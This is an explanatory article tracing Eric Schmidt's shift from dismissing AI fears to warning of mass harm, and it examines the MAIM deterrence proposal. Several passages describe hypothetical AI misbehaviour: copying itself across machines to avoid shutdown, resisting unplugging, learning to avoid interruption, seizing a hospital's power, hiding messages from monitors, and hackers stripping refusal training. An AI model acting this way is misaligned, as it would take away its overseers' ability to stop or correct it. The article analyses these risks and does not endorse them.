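# Eric Schmidt's move from dismissing AI fears to warning of catastrophic risk

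## Schmidt's early case against AI fears, and the national security commission (2014 to 2022)

Eric Schmidt is an American software engineer and businessman who ran Google as chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He then chaired Google's board and, from 2015, that of its new parent company, Alphabet. Since then he has worked mainly as an investor, a philanthropist and an adviser to the US government on technology and defence. In the 2010s he was one of the most prominent people to dismiss fears about artificial intelligence. In May 2023 he warned that AI could harm or kill very many people, and in 2025 he co-wrote a strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for deterring states from racing to build the most powerful systems.

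The remark most often contrasted with Schmidt's later warnings dates from May 2018, and many accounts misstate his position at the time. He announced in December 2017 that he would step down as Alphabet's chairman, did so in January 2018, and had a successor by early February. This is probably why TechCrunch dated his departure to December and 9to5Google's *Google advisor/ former CEO says Elon Musk ‘exactly wrong’ on AI* dated it to February. By May he was a board member and technical adviser, but the photo caption in MobileSyrup's *Eric Schmidt says AI is good for humanity, Elon Musk is wrong* still identified him as chairman.

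A few terms clarify what Schmidt was and wasn't denying. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Misuse risk is the harm people do when they use an AI system for bad ends, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control is the harm that follows when an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. An existential risk, in standard usage, is a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse, though Schmidt later used the phrase for something less severe. Most misuse is nowhere near existential, and a person can consistently worry a good deal about misuse while thinking loss of control is science fiction, which is roughly where Schmidt stood in 2018.

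### The argument against worrying

In 2014 Schmidt was responding mostly to fears about jobs. At a Financial Times event in New York he called such concerns "to some degree misguided" and pointed to the loom, which put weavers out of work but gave everyone better ways of getting clothes made. In *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns*, Donnelly set the remark beside an article from the previous week in which the physicist Stephen Hawking asked whether anyone could control AI at all in the long run. Schmidt's comments about looms and wages don't address Hawking's question, so they are weak evidence of what he thought about catastrophe.

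By 2016 he was addressing catastrophe directly. His case had several parts, which he made on different occasions and never assembled in one place.

Schmidt cared most about the size of AI's benefits. On 25 May 2018, an interviewer at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, asked him about Elon Musk's warnings. "I think Elon is exactly wrong," he said. According to 9to5Google's transcript, he went on to say that AI makes every citizen smarter, lets people live longer with less pain and disease, and makes economic and social systems more fluid. He added that AI would help a shrinking workforce support an ageing population.

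As evidence, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) recalled in *Let’s Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* that people once expected the Kodak camera to destroy art and thought electricity too dangerous, until millions had used both. Sebastian Thrun had led Google's self-driving car project. The article also argues that self-driving cars get safer faster than human drivers do, because people learn mostly from their own mistakes, whereas one car's error can teach the whole fleet. This is a good argument about cars, but it depends on the errors being small enough that engineers can study them afterwards and correct the next version.

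The article is milder than its title. It grants that doomsday scenarios are "worth thoughtful consideration" and cites research at Google and elsewhere on ensuring that people can interrupt an AI system. Still, it concludes that excitement about the possibilities far outweighs the "hypothetical, long-term concerns". It doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be, so the basis for that comparison is unclear.

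Schmidt also thought the technology was too limited to be dangerous. In March 2016, the month Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he told an audience at Columbia University that fears of computers running amok belonged in films. According to *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016), he argued that AI had hit a huge computational roadblock and could solve problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them. Teams of people had worked on AlphaGo for two years. His argument was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it justified long-term calm only if the roadblock lasted, and AI systems now work for hours on problems that nobody has defined for them in that way.

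The last part of Schmidt's case was that people could turn a dangerous AI off. At the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm in June 2016, someone asked him about a machine becoming intelligent enough to want to destroy people. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* quotes him as replying, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then imagined the AI copying itself from machine to machine while people raced to shut each one down, and dismissed the scenario as a movie.

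For this to work, people have to notice the danger in time, still be able to stop the system, and agree to stop it. Schmidt said people would notice and assumed the rest. Researchers at Google's own laboratory, DeepMind, and colleagues at Oxford had just written "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Lilly discussed alongside Schmidt's remarks in *Google's Schmidt Claims Fears Of Killer Skynet AI Wiping Out Humans*. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruption if being interrupted reduces its reward. The researchers showed how to remove that incentive in some kinds of learning system. Their work is compatible with Schmidt's optimism, but it treats the off switch as something engineers have to build correctly.

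In Stockholm he also said that Hawking and Musk, though brilliant, were not computer scientists. This was true but a weak objection, because one of Hawking's co-authors on the 2014 article was Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

### Misuse and the telephone

Schmidt did acknowledge that AI could be misused. At Columbia he said that Google's leaders worried about AI in the hands of dictators. In August 2016, Hackett (2016) described him as an adviser to the Pentagon and reported the same concern. In Paris in 2018, Schmidt said that Musk was worried about people misusing AI and added, "I am too". But he argued that the benefits were larger and that society could deal with the misuse as it had with earlier inventions. He said that nobody would refuse to invent the telephone because evil people might use it; they would build it and "try to find a way to police the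 misuse".

Musk's main fear was largely about losing control of AI. As the International Business Times noted at the time, he had called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared AI research to "summoning the demon", and he wanted governments to regulate AI before it got out of hand. Schmidt restated this as a fear of misuse and responded to that instead, so the most famous line of his early period barely addresses Musk's worry.

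As an argument about misuse, the telephone analogy holds only when each crime is small. A telephone fraudster has to make many calls to do much damage, and his victims survive to complain, so the police can catch him along the way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the authorities stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Ten thousand attempted frauds at $1,000 each then cost the victims $100,000 in total, which a society can live with. But if the police are equally effective against 100 attempts to release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, one attempt succeeds and 10,000 people die. Where a single misuse can kill thousands, the authorities have to stop nearly every attempt beforehand. In practice, that means restricting who gets the dangerous materials or knowledge, a kind of control nobody applies to the telephone.

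Whether AI is more like the telephone or a pathogen is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since 2018. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. It also describes one of the main safeguards, checking orders for synthetic DNA against lists of known pathogens, as increasingly insufficient. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), however, found that using AI to create a new agent capable of causing a pandemic is challenging at every phase, from design to building and testing. The two findings are compatible, since the trials measured planning and the National Academies assessed the design of new organisms.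 Together they suggest that the knowledge barrier is getting lower but the laboratory work still offers some protection.

Schmidt said in Paris that the benefits were overwhelming "today", and no AI system of 2018 could help anyone much with a pathogen. His analogy was a reasonable account of the AI he knew, but a poor guide to later AI, because it offered no way to tell when it would stop applying.

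### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

A few months after the Paris interview, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Schmidt became its chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the law required the commission to study how the United States could stay competitive in AI, along with the risks of military use and ethical concerns. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners. They included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which drew complaints about conflicts of interest.

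The commissioners delivered their final report in March 2021. All 15 had to agree on it, so not every sentence necessarily reflects Schmidt's own views. The best evidence of those is the opening letter he signed with Work, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, whose tone is very different from that of his earlier remarks about the telephone. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". They expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into smart weapons. They proposed that the government adopt AI much faster, because they thought it could not otherwise defend itself. Schmidt had suggested something similar at Columbia in 2016, when he said that AI might become a "defensive shield" for the world's computer networks.

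China is the report's main subject. The commissioners judged in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work called it "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", and Defense One (2021) reported that Schmidt had said publicly he believed China was catching up. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies. They did not call for a complete break, and Klein, in the South China Morning Post, highlighted their view that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting all trade in technology.

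The commissioners asked Congress to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) describes this as doubling the budget every year from $1 billion in fiscal 2020, though at that rate it would have reached $32 billion a year early. They also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. The two targets add up to $40 billion, which is probably where Schmidt and Work got the $40 billion they called "a modest down payment". In their letter, they also asked for perhaps $35 billion more to rebuild chip manufacturing and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

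Congress funded far less AI research than the commission recommended. Non-defence spending was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The commission's plan required $16 billion for that year. CSIS put private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander authorises their use. They trusted the Pentagon's procedures to ensure this and saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous ones. They also accepted that unchecked use around the world could unintentionally escalate a conflict.

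The commissioners were stricter about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to declare the same. Although no one could verify such promises, the commissioners thought them worth having because a state has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs. They also recommended regular talks with China about AI and crisis stability, modelled on existing talks with Russia. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* acknowledged this attention to escalation but observed that much of the report was about using civilian computing talent for military purposes.

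Biological threats get much less space in the summary, where the commissioners wrote that biosecurity "must become a top-tier priority in national security policy". In a January 2021 draft, the NSCAI predicted more specifically that AI would help create "precisely engineered biological agents". The commission Schmidt chaired had therefore named the clearest counterexample to his telephone analogy less than three years after he offered it.

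NSCAI's chapter on testing, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, comes closest to discussing loss of control. The commissioners wrote that current systems were often brittle at the edges of their competence, and that those edges were hard to predict. They called for "an entirely new type" of testing, continuous monitoring of systems in use, and the ability to fix critical flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters". Their concern was malfunction, such as a machine misreading an image or breaking down in unfamiliar conditions. The chapter does not discuss a capable machine that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction, perhaps because the commission's January draft had described breakthroughs towards AGI as "decades away" and in no way guaranteed. The draft still urged the United States to work towards more human-like systems.

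### The Age of AI, and the nuclear comparison

Later in 2021 Schmidt published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. Much of the book is about what happens to human reason when people rely on machines whose conclusions they can't explain. Its chapter on security reads almost like a reply to Schmidt's own views in 2018. It argues that few technologies until now have had both civilian and military uses, spread easily, and been hugely destructive. Railways spread easily and served armies, but weren't very destructive. Nuclear technology is destructive, but it needs so much equipment that governments can keep control of it. Hunting rifles are everywhere, but they can't destroy a city. *The Age of AI* argues that AI would break this pattern. It also raises the possibility that a cyberweapon using AI could learn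 and spread well beyond its intended target, and it urges the leaders of rival powers to talk regularly about the kinds of war they want to avoid.

Schmidt took the nuclear comparison further at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2022. He admitted that in Google's early days he had been naive about the power of information. He then recalled how the nuclear powers of the 1950s and 1960s had worked towards a rule of no surprises about weapons tests, and said that nobody was working on an equivalent for AI. He feared a spiral between the United States and China in which each side sees the other preparing, assumes the worst and prepares in turn. His comparison was about distrust between governments, not about whether an AI system might itself kill as many people as a bomb.

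By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Schmidt had publicly expressed concern about dictators, terrorists, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, unreliable weapons and an arms race with China. Nearly all of these dangers come from people or from machines that malfunction. The partial exception is a cyberweapon that escapes its makers' control, but that concern was limited to one kind of weapon. He had not yet said in public that a general-purpose AI might improve itself beyond human control, and he had not withdrawn his answer in Stockholm that people would simply turn it off.

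## What he has warned of since 2023: mass harm, self-improving AI and when to switch it off

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schmidt told The Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London that his concern about AI was "actually existential". He defined existential risk as "many, many, many people harmed or killed", the Australian magazine Information Age reported.

That is a much lower bar than the standard one, human extinction or permanent collapse. Covid-19 killed millions of people and would easily pass Schmidt's test, yet hardly anyone thought humanity wouldn't recover. So the remark commits him to the view that AI could cause a disaster as bad as a pandemic or a large war. He may also believe that AI could end humanity, but that doesn't follow from what he said in London.

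### Cyberattacks, new biology and terrorists

Schmidt described two ways this might happen, "not today but reasonably soon". In one, AI systems find zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Because no fix exists yet, every computer running the software stays open to attack until somebody notices. A skilled person may need weeks to find one such flaw in a well-tested program. If an AI could find them cheaply, a small group could break into hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws first, but they then have to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it.

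In the other scenario, AI systems "discover new kinds of biology", by which he presumably meant new pathogens. He conceded that all this was "fiction today", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*.

The cyber scenario became real within about eighteen months. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable, previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The biological scenario is probably further off, because the National Academies found that designing and building a new pathogen is hard.

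Schmidt also compared AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that," he said. This implies almost the opposite of his 2018 telephone analogy: that people survive a dangerous technology when most of them can't get hold of it, and that AI might have no equivalent bottleneck. The uranium comparison is a bigger change in his view of misuse than the word "existential" is. (Advanced chips might be the bottleneck, and MAIM, the strategy he co-wrote two years later, relies partly on controlling them.)

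Schmidt offered no solution in London. Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) says he did not expect the United States to set up a new AI regulator and called the problem "a broader question for society".

In 2025 he was more specific about who might do the harm. In a BBC interview that February he named North Korea, Iran and Russia, and said he worried about an "Osama bin Laden" scenario, in which one evil person uses the technology against innocent people. AI models learn things in training that would help someone kill, and developers then train them to refuse dangerous questions. At the Sifted Summit in London that October, Schmidt said there was evidence that hackers could remove those refusals from both open and closed models. They can do this because refusal training mostly hides what a model knows rather than erasing it. Misuse of open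 models is harder to stop because anyone can download them and their developers can't recall them. Developers also can't see how people use them, so nobody can notice misuse and call the police, as a telephone company could.

### How an AI might improve itself

The dangers above all involve misuse. Schmidt's warnings about loss of control mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same, with less and less human work. He discussed it in a Harvard talk called "Our AI Future". The talk was public by May 2024 and is probably the conversation with the political scientist Graham Allison that the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* covered in October 2023. Nikola's *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that people are okay as long as the system "isn't busy learning on its own".

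The process might start with engineers giving an AI system some of their own work, such as writing code and running experiments on small models. The company would use the results to train a better model, then give that model a larger share of the work on the next one. People would first stop writing the code, then stop choosing the experiments, and eventually stop checking the results because they could no longer understand them.

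Whether AI's self-improvement accelerates beyond control depends on whether each round takes less time than the last. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first round takes twelve months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together then take less than 24 months, however many there are, and towards the end of the second year AI improves faster than anyone can react. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, every round takes twelve months and progress stays steady.

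Some of the work may also be hard to speed up. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview Schmidt gave that October, building a leading model takes about six months and testing it takes two more. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the rounds could not shrink to days if computers still needed months to train each model.

In the Harvard talk, Schmidt illustrated the danger with an "evil person" who tells a computer to learn everything. It learns French, science and politics. Then it learns about electricity, works out that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. This is a simple version of the usual argument for worrying about loss of control, which is that more resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may take them without permission and without any aim of causing harm. The "evil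 person" makes the story partly one of misuse, but the argument works just as well with a careless person.

### When to pull the plug

Schmidt has named several signs that it may be time to switch an AI system off. The best known is self-improvement. On ABC News on 15 December 2024, he said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He expected companies to reach that point gradually, through a series of decisions that starts with agents, moves on to more powerful goals and ends when someone tells the computer to "learn everything and do everything" (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*). A related sign is that systems set their own goals. Schmidt predicted computers that run "on their own, deciding what they want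 to do" (Quartz).

The other sign comes from the Harvard talk, where he imagined computers talking to each other in a language that people can't understand. News outlets keep reporting this remark as news. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) ran a version of it in September, along with a forecast that millions of AI agents would be working together within five years. But Schmidt had described the same trends in a 2024 Stanford interview, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, so the five years probably end in 2029 rather than 2031.

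The unreadable language is the easiest of these signs to act on. Companies monitor AI agents partly by reading what the agents write, and anyone who looked at the logs would notice if the text became unreadable (though agents could in principle hide messages in ordinary English). Self-improvement has no such clear starting point, because people hand over the work a little at a time.

Schmidt's answer in Stockholm in 2016 was to switch AI off, and he gave the same answer in the Harvard talk. He offered "We're going to unplug them all" as a prediction, to rebut the story of runaway superintelligence.

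By December 2024 he had turned the prediction into a demand. When the ABC interviewer George Stephanopoulos suggested that such a system might resist being unplugged, Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug". He no longer took it for granted that somebody would be there, but he didn't say how that person would switch the system off if it resisted.

Unplugging the system could fail in three ways. The system might copy itself onto other computers before anyone acted, a scenario Schmidt dismissed in 2016 as a movie. Hospitals and banks might depend on it by then, so whoever was in charge would hesitate because switching it off would hurt people. Or the company running it might hold back because it would lose a fortune while its competitors carried on. A government could solve that last problem by ordering every company to stop at once, and at Harvard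 Schmidt expected "a very serious regulatory response" when self-improvement began. But no government can unplug machines in another country, and MAIM is meant to address that problem.

*Genesis*, the book Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, puts more emphasis on what people do beforehand. It came out on 19 November 2024, according to Princeton University (2024), about a year after Kissinger's death. The book discusses changing human beings to keep up with AI, for instance by linking brains to machines, but raises concerns about doing so. It favours teaching AI human values, including the unwritten norms people pick up by living in a society.

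According to the notice for the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Genesis* event, the stakes include applications that could "crush millions of human beings and subordinate mankind". On ABC, Schmidt spoke of using AI's power while "preserving human dignity and values", and The Hill's *Former Google CEO* quotes him calling that balance "hugely hard". He added that Kissinger had felt strongly that the future of intelligence "should not be left to people like me". If so, a technology company shouldn't be the only one deciding when to switch an AI system off.

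### His forecasts

Schmidt has come to expect AGI much sooner than he once did. In the interview about *The Age of AI* in GZERO Media's *TRANSCRIPT*, he speculated that AI would approach human-level intelligence "within a few decades". At Harvard he expected AGI "in the next few years". In 2025 he began to talk about a "San Francisco consensus", the belief among people who build AI that it will transform the world in about three years. RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt* and redasadki.me's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* both give his own estimate as about six years. Counted from 2025, the consensus forecast is for about 2028 and Schmidt's is for about 2031.

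InternetUA's summary of Schmidt's October 2026 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, includes a forecast of AGI in 5 to 10 years but attributes it to "experts". Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, quotes the same interview on other subjects and gives no date for AGI. This is too little evidence to attribute the forecast to Schmidt or to conclude from it that he had grown more cautious.

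Current systems do have a limit, according to the same summary, which says that a model trained on all the mathematics of 1902 could not discover general relativity, but also that AI had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems in the previous month. The missing ability therefore seems to be applying a pattern from one field to another, such as using fluid dynamics to design a battery, rather than simply solving hard problems.

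The deadline has passed for two forecasts Schmidt made in April 2025 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded. According to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, he predicted that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and surpass the best people in fields such as mathematics.

Schmidt's forecast about programmers was wrong as stated. AI took over much of the coding, but companies did not get rid of most of their programmers. Even Anthropic, a leading AI developer, still had engineers, and *When AI builds itself* reports that they were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. His forecast about mathematics was much more accurate. By autumn 2026, at most a few months after his deadline, AI was solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians.

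Schmidt's claims about self-improvement are harder to judge, because he has announced it more than once. "The computers are now doing self-improvement," he said at the April 2025 event. In March 2026, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he was still discussing recursive self-improvement as a prediction of the San Francisco consensus. On 29 November 2026, a post on X quoted him as saying that its effects were so shocking that he couldn't keep up, and that "It's occurring now, this month". Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, relays the post but gives no place or date for the remark, so this quotation is weaker evidence than the other two.

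Whether Schmidt was right depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defines it as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without people, and wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case it happened. By that definition Schmidt was clearly premature in 2025, and probably in November 2026 too. If AI only has to do a large and growing share of the work, he was early but right. Even then, it would be uncertain whether progress would accelerate uncontrollably, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical.

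Schmidt's loose use of "self-improvement" undermines his advice about unplugging AI, because his statements don't make clear when to do it. In December 2024 he said that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it could improve itself. In a speech four months later, he said that computers were doing so. He doesn't call for unplugging any system in City AM's account of that speech or in the November 2026 post, and he has opposed a pause in AI development. He may have meant something weaker by "self-improvement" in the later remarks, or he may not think it is a sufficient reason to act.

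### Jobs, and the July 2026 letter

At Columbia in 2016, Schmidt said there was "no evidence the stuff we do creates a permanent underclass", according to Fortune (2016). In London in 2023, on the same day he warned about mass deaths, he still rejected talk of large-scale job losses. He predicted that falling birth rates would mean too many jobs and too few people for at least the next 30 years.

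In July 2026 he was one of more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, who signed an open letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks including "large-scale job displacement". Three months later Schmidt told Tangen that a company with 10,000 employees probably had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need".

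These statements are barely consistent with the 2023 one, since people who lose their jobs at one company may find work elsewhere, and the letter presents displacement as a possibility. But it is hard to imagine Schmidt signing the letter in 2023. His signature isn't evidence about his fear of catastrophe, because the letter is about the economy and its signatories include both Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI might cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun, who has long ridiculed the idea.

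### Why he changed his mind

Schmidt does not seem to have explained in public why he became more worried. When he told a security conference in February 2017 that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI, he meant that he had underestimated how useful it would be (Hackett, 2017, *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*). He went on dismissing Musk's fears for at least another year.

He also remained hopeful about the benefits. In November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that people like to talk about the downsides "because fear is a great motivator", but Mao and Patel (2024) report that he was optimistic himself. Two years later he complained that his own industry talked too much about the downsides, even though he had told a room of chief executives that AI might kill very many people. "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives," he says in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks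 AI has a marketing problem*.

He has come closest to explaining his change of view when talking about AlphaGo's victory in 2016. In a later TED interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he recalled that the program had invented a move nobody had seen in 2,500 years of play. "We understood that these algorithms were new and powerful," he said. But in the month of AlphaGo's victory, he told his Columbia audience that AI had hit a roadblock.

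Schmidt most likely changed his mind because he stopped believing in the roadblock. Much of his early calm depended on AI staying limited, and between the GZERO interview and the Harvard talk, his estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from a few decades to a few years. That change gave him good reason to worry about both misuse and loss of control, even if he still thinks as highly of the benefits. Kissinger may also have influenced him, since Schmidt often cites him on who should make the decisions.

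## The 2025 proposal to deter a race to superintelligence

On 5 March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper proposes what a government might do about a dangerous AI project in another country, where it can't simply shut the project down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state racing to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can keep states from racing. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return.

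The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track where advanced chips go, protect trained models from theft, and make sure developers build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, a state would strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI, for instance by making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cut off the supply. This is in slight tension with deterrence, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a state is keeping up or trying to pull away.

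Hendrycks and his co-authors, including Schmidt, reject three other strategies. A hands-off approach would let developers build and release what they liked, which would make dangerous capabilities available to terrorists. A moratorium would halt development, either now or once tests found something dangerous, but they doubt that any major power would stop at that point, since armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. They also oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence first and keep a monopoly on it, arguing that China would respond. A US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

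### The argument for MAIM

If a state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could invent weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces. The paper compares this advantage to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the people who made it. Even a sincere promise to use the system peacefully doesn't address the danger of losing control.

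The argument also needs rivals to be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later defended this premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point out that a leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Schmidt did not sign this reply, so it isn't direct evidence of his views. If rivals have both the motive and the means, a state that understands this will expect to lose its investment and won't make the attempt.

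The possible responses escalate in steps. A state starts by spying on the rival's project. It can then sabotage the work covertly, for example by spoiling a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres are a last resort, with wider hostilities beyond them. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side several chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether those steps are enough.

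Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the standoff between the leading AI powers, because each could cripple the other's projects. They also recommend that states make this standoff safer by discussing which projects they would not tolerate, building data centres away from cities, and developing ways to inspect each other's computing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs the description with the recommendation, and a commenter who defended the paper beneath their article agreed that it could have been clearer. The difference matters because either could be right without the other. States might be bound to sabotage one another even if it ended in war, or MAIM might be the safest arrangement available and never come about.

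### When would a rival attack?

This example, which is not in the paper, shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds or escapes control, s the chance that sabotage works, L the rival's loss if the project succeeds or escapes control, and C the rival's loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose p × L. An attack prevents a share s of that expected loss, so the rival attacks if p × s × L exceeds C.

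Suppose p is 0.2, L is 100 and C is 8. If s is 0.5, an attack saves 10, which is more than C, so the rival attacks. If s is 0.3, an attack saves only 6, so the rival holds back. The break-even value of s is 0.4, so a fairly modest improvement in the defence of data centres would make the threat no longer credible.

Each step on the escalation ladder has its own chance of success, s, and cost, C. A covert cyberattack might have only a 10% chance of working but a cost of 1. It would then save 2, so the rival would try it even if a missile strike weren't worthwhile. This makes covert sabotage the most credible part of MAIM, though probably not the part that would stop a determined state.

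Most of the criticism amounts to a claim about one of these four quantities.

### Would the rival know?

The rival has to estimate p from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on watching chips, computing power and data centres, because progress may come from better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model developed for much less than its American competitors spent.

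In the example, a project with a true p of 0.1 isn't worth attacking even if s is 0.5, because the attack would prevent a loss of 5 but cause a loss of 8. If the rival's spies report a p of 0.2, the rival starts a conflict by mistake. If they underestimate p instead, the rival ignores a real bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it can go to war over a bad estimate more quickly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he and two RAND colleagues gave in 2025 that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

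A better answer is that inspections would make the estimates more accurate. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of losing control of AI, finds this circular. He notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need the inspections to know when to make the threat. Ordinary spying could start the process while AI companies remain easy to penetrate, but this would be harder once they had tightened their security.

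### Where is the red line?

Even a well-informed rival has to decide when to act, and AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this tactic salami slicing.

Judging by the example, this objection seems somewhat overstated. Suppose s is 0.5 and each step adds 0.01 to p. Preventing one step is worth 0.5, far less than the cost of 8, but the steps add up, and an attack becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.16. Salami slicing therefore works only against a rival that judges each step separately or loses track of the total. A rival is quite likely to lose track, though, because the total is so hard to observe.

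Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion", which means fully autonomous AI research, the strongest form of recursive self-improvement. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, and no state has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid.

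Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that a vague threat can deter. Their red line is less convincing, because full autonomy would come only at the end of a gradual handover to AI. MIRI points out that a rival that waited until then would have very little room for error. MIRI prefers a much earlier line, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would hold back a lot of harmless and useful AI that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to be able to build.

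### Would sabotage work?

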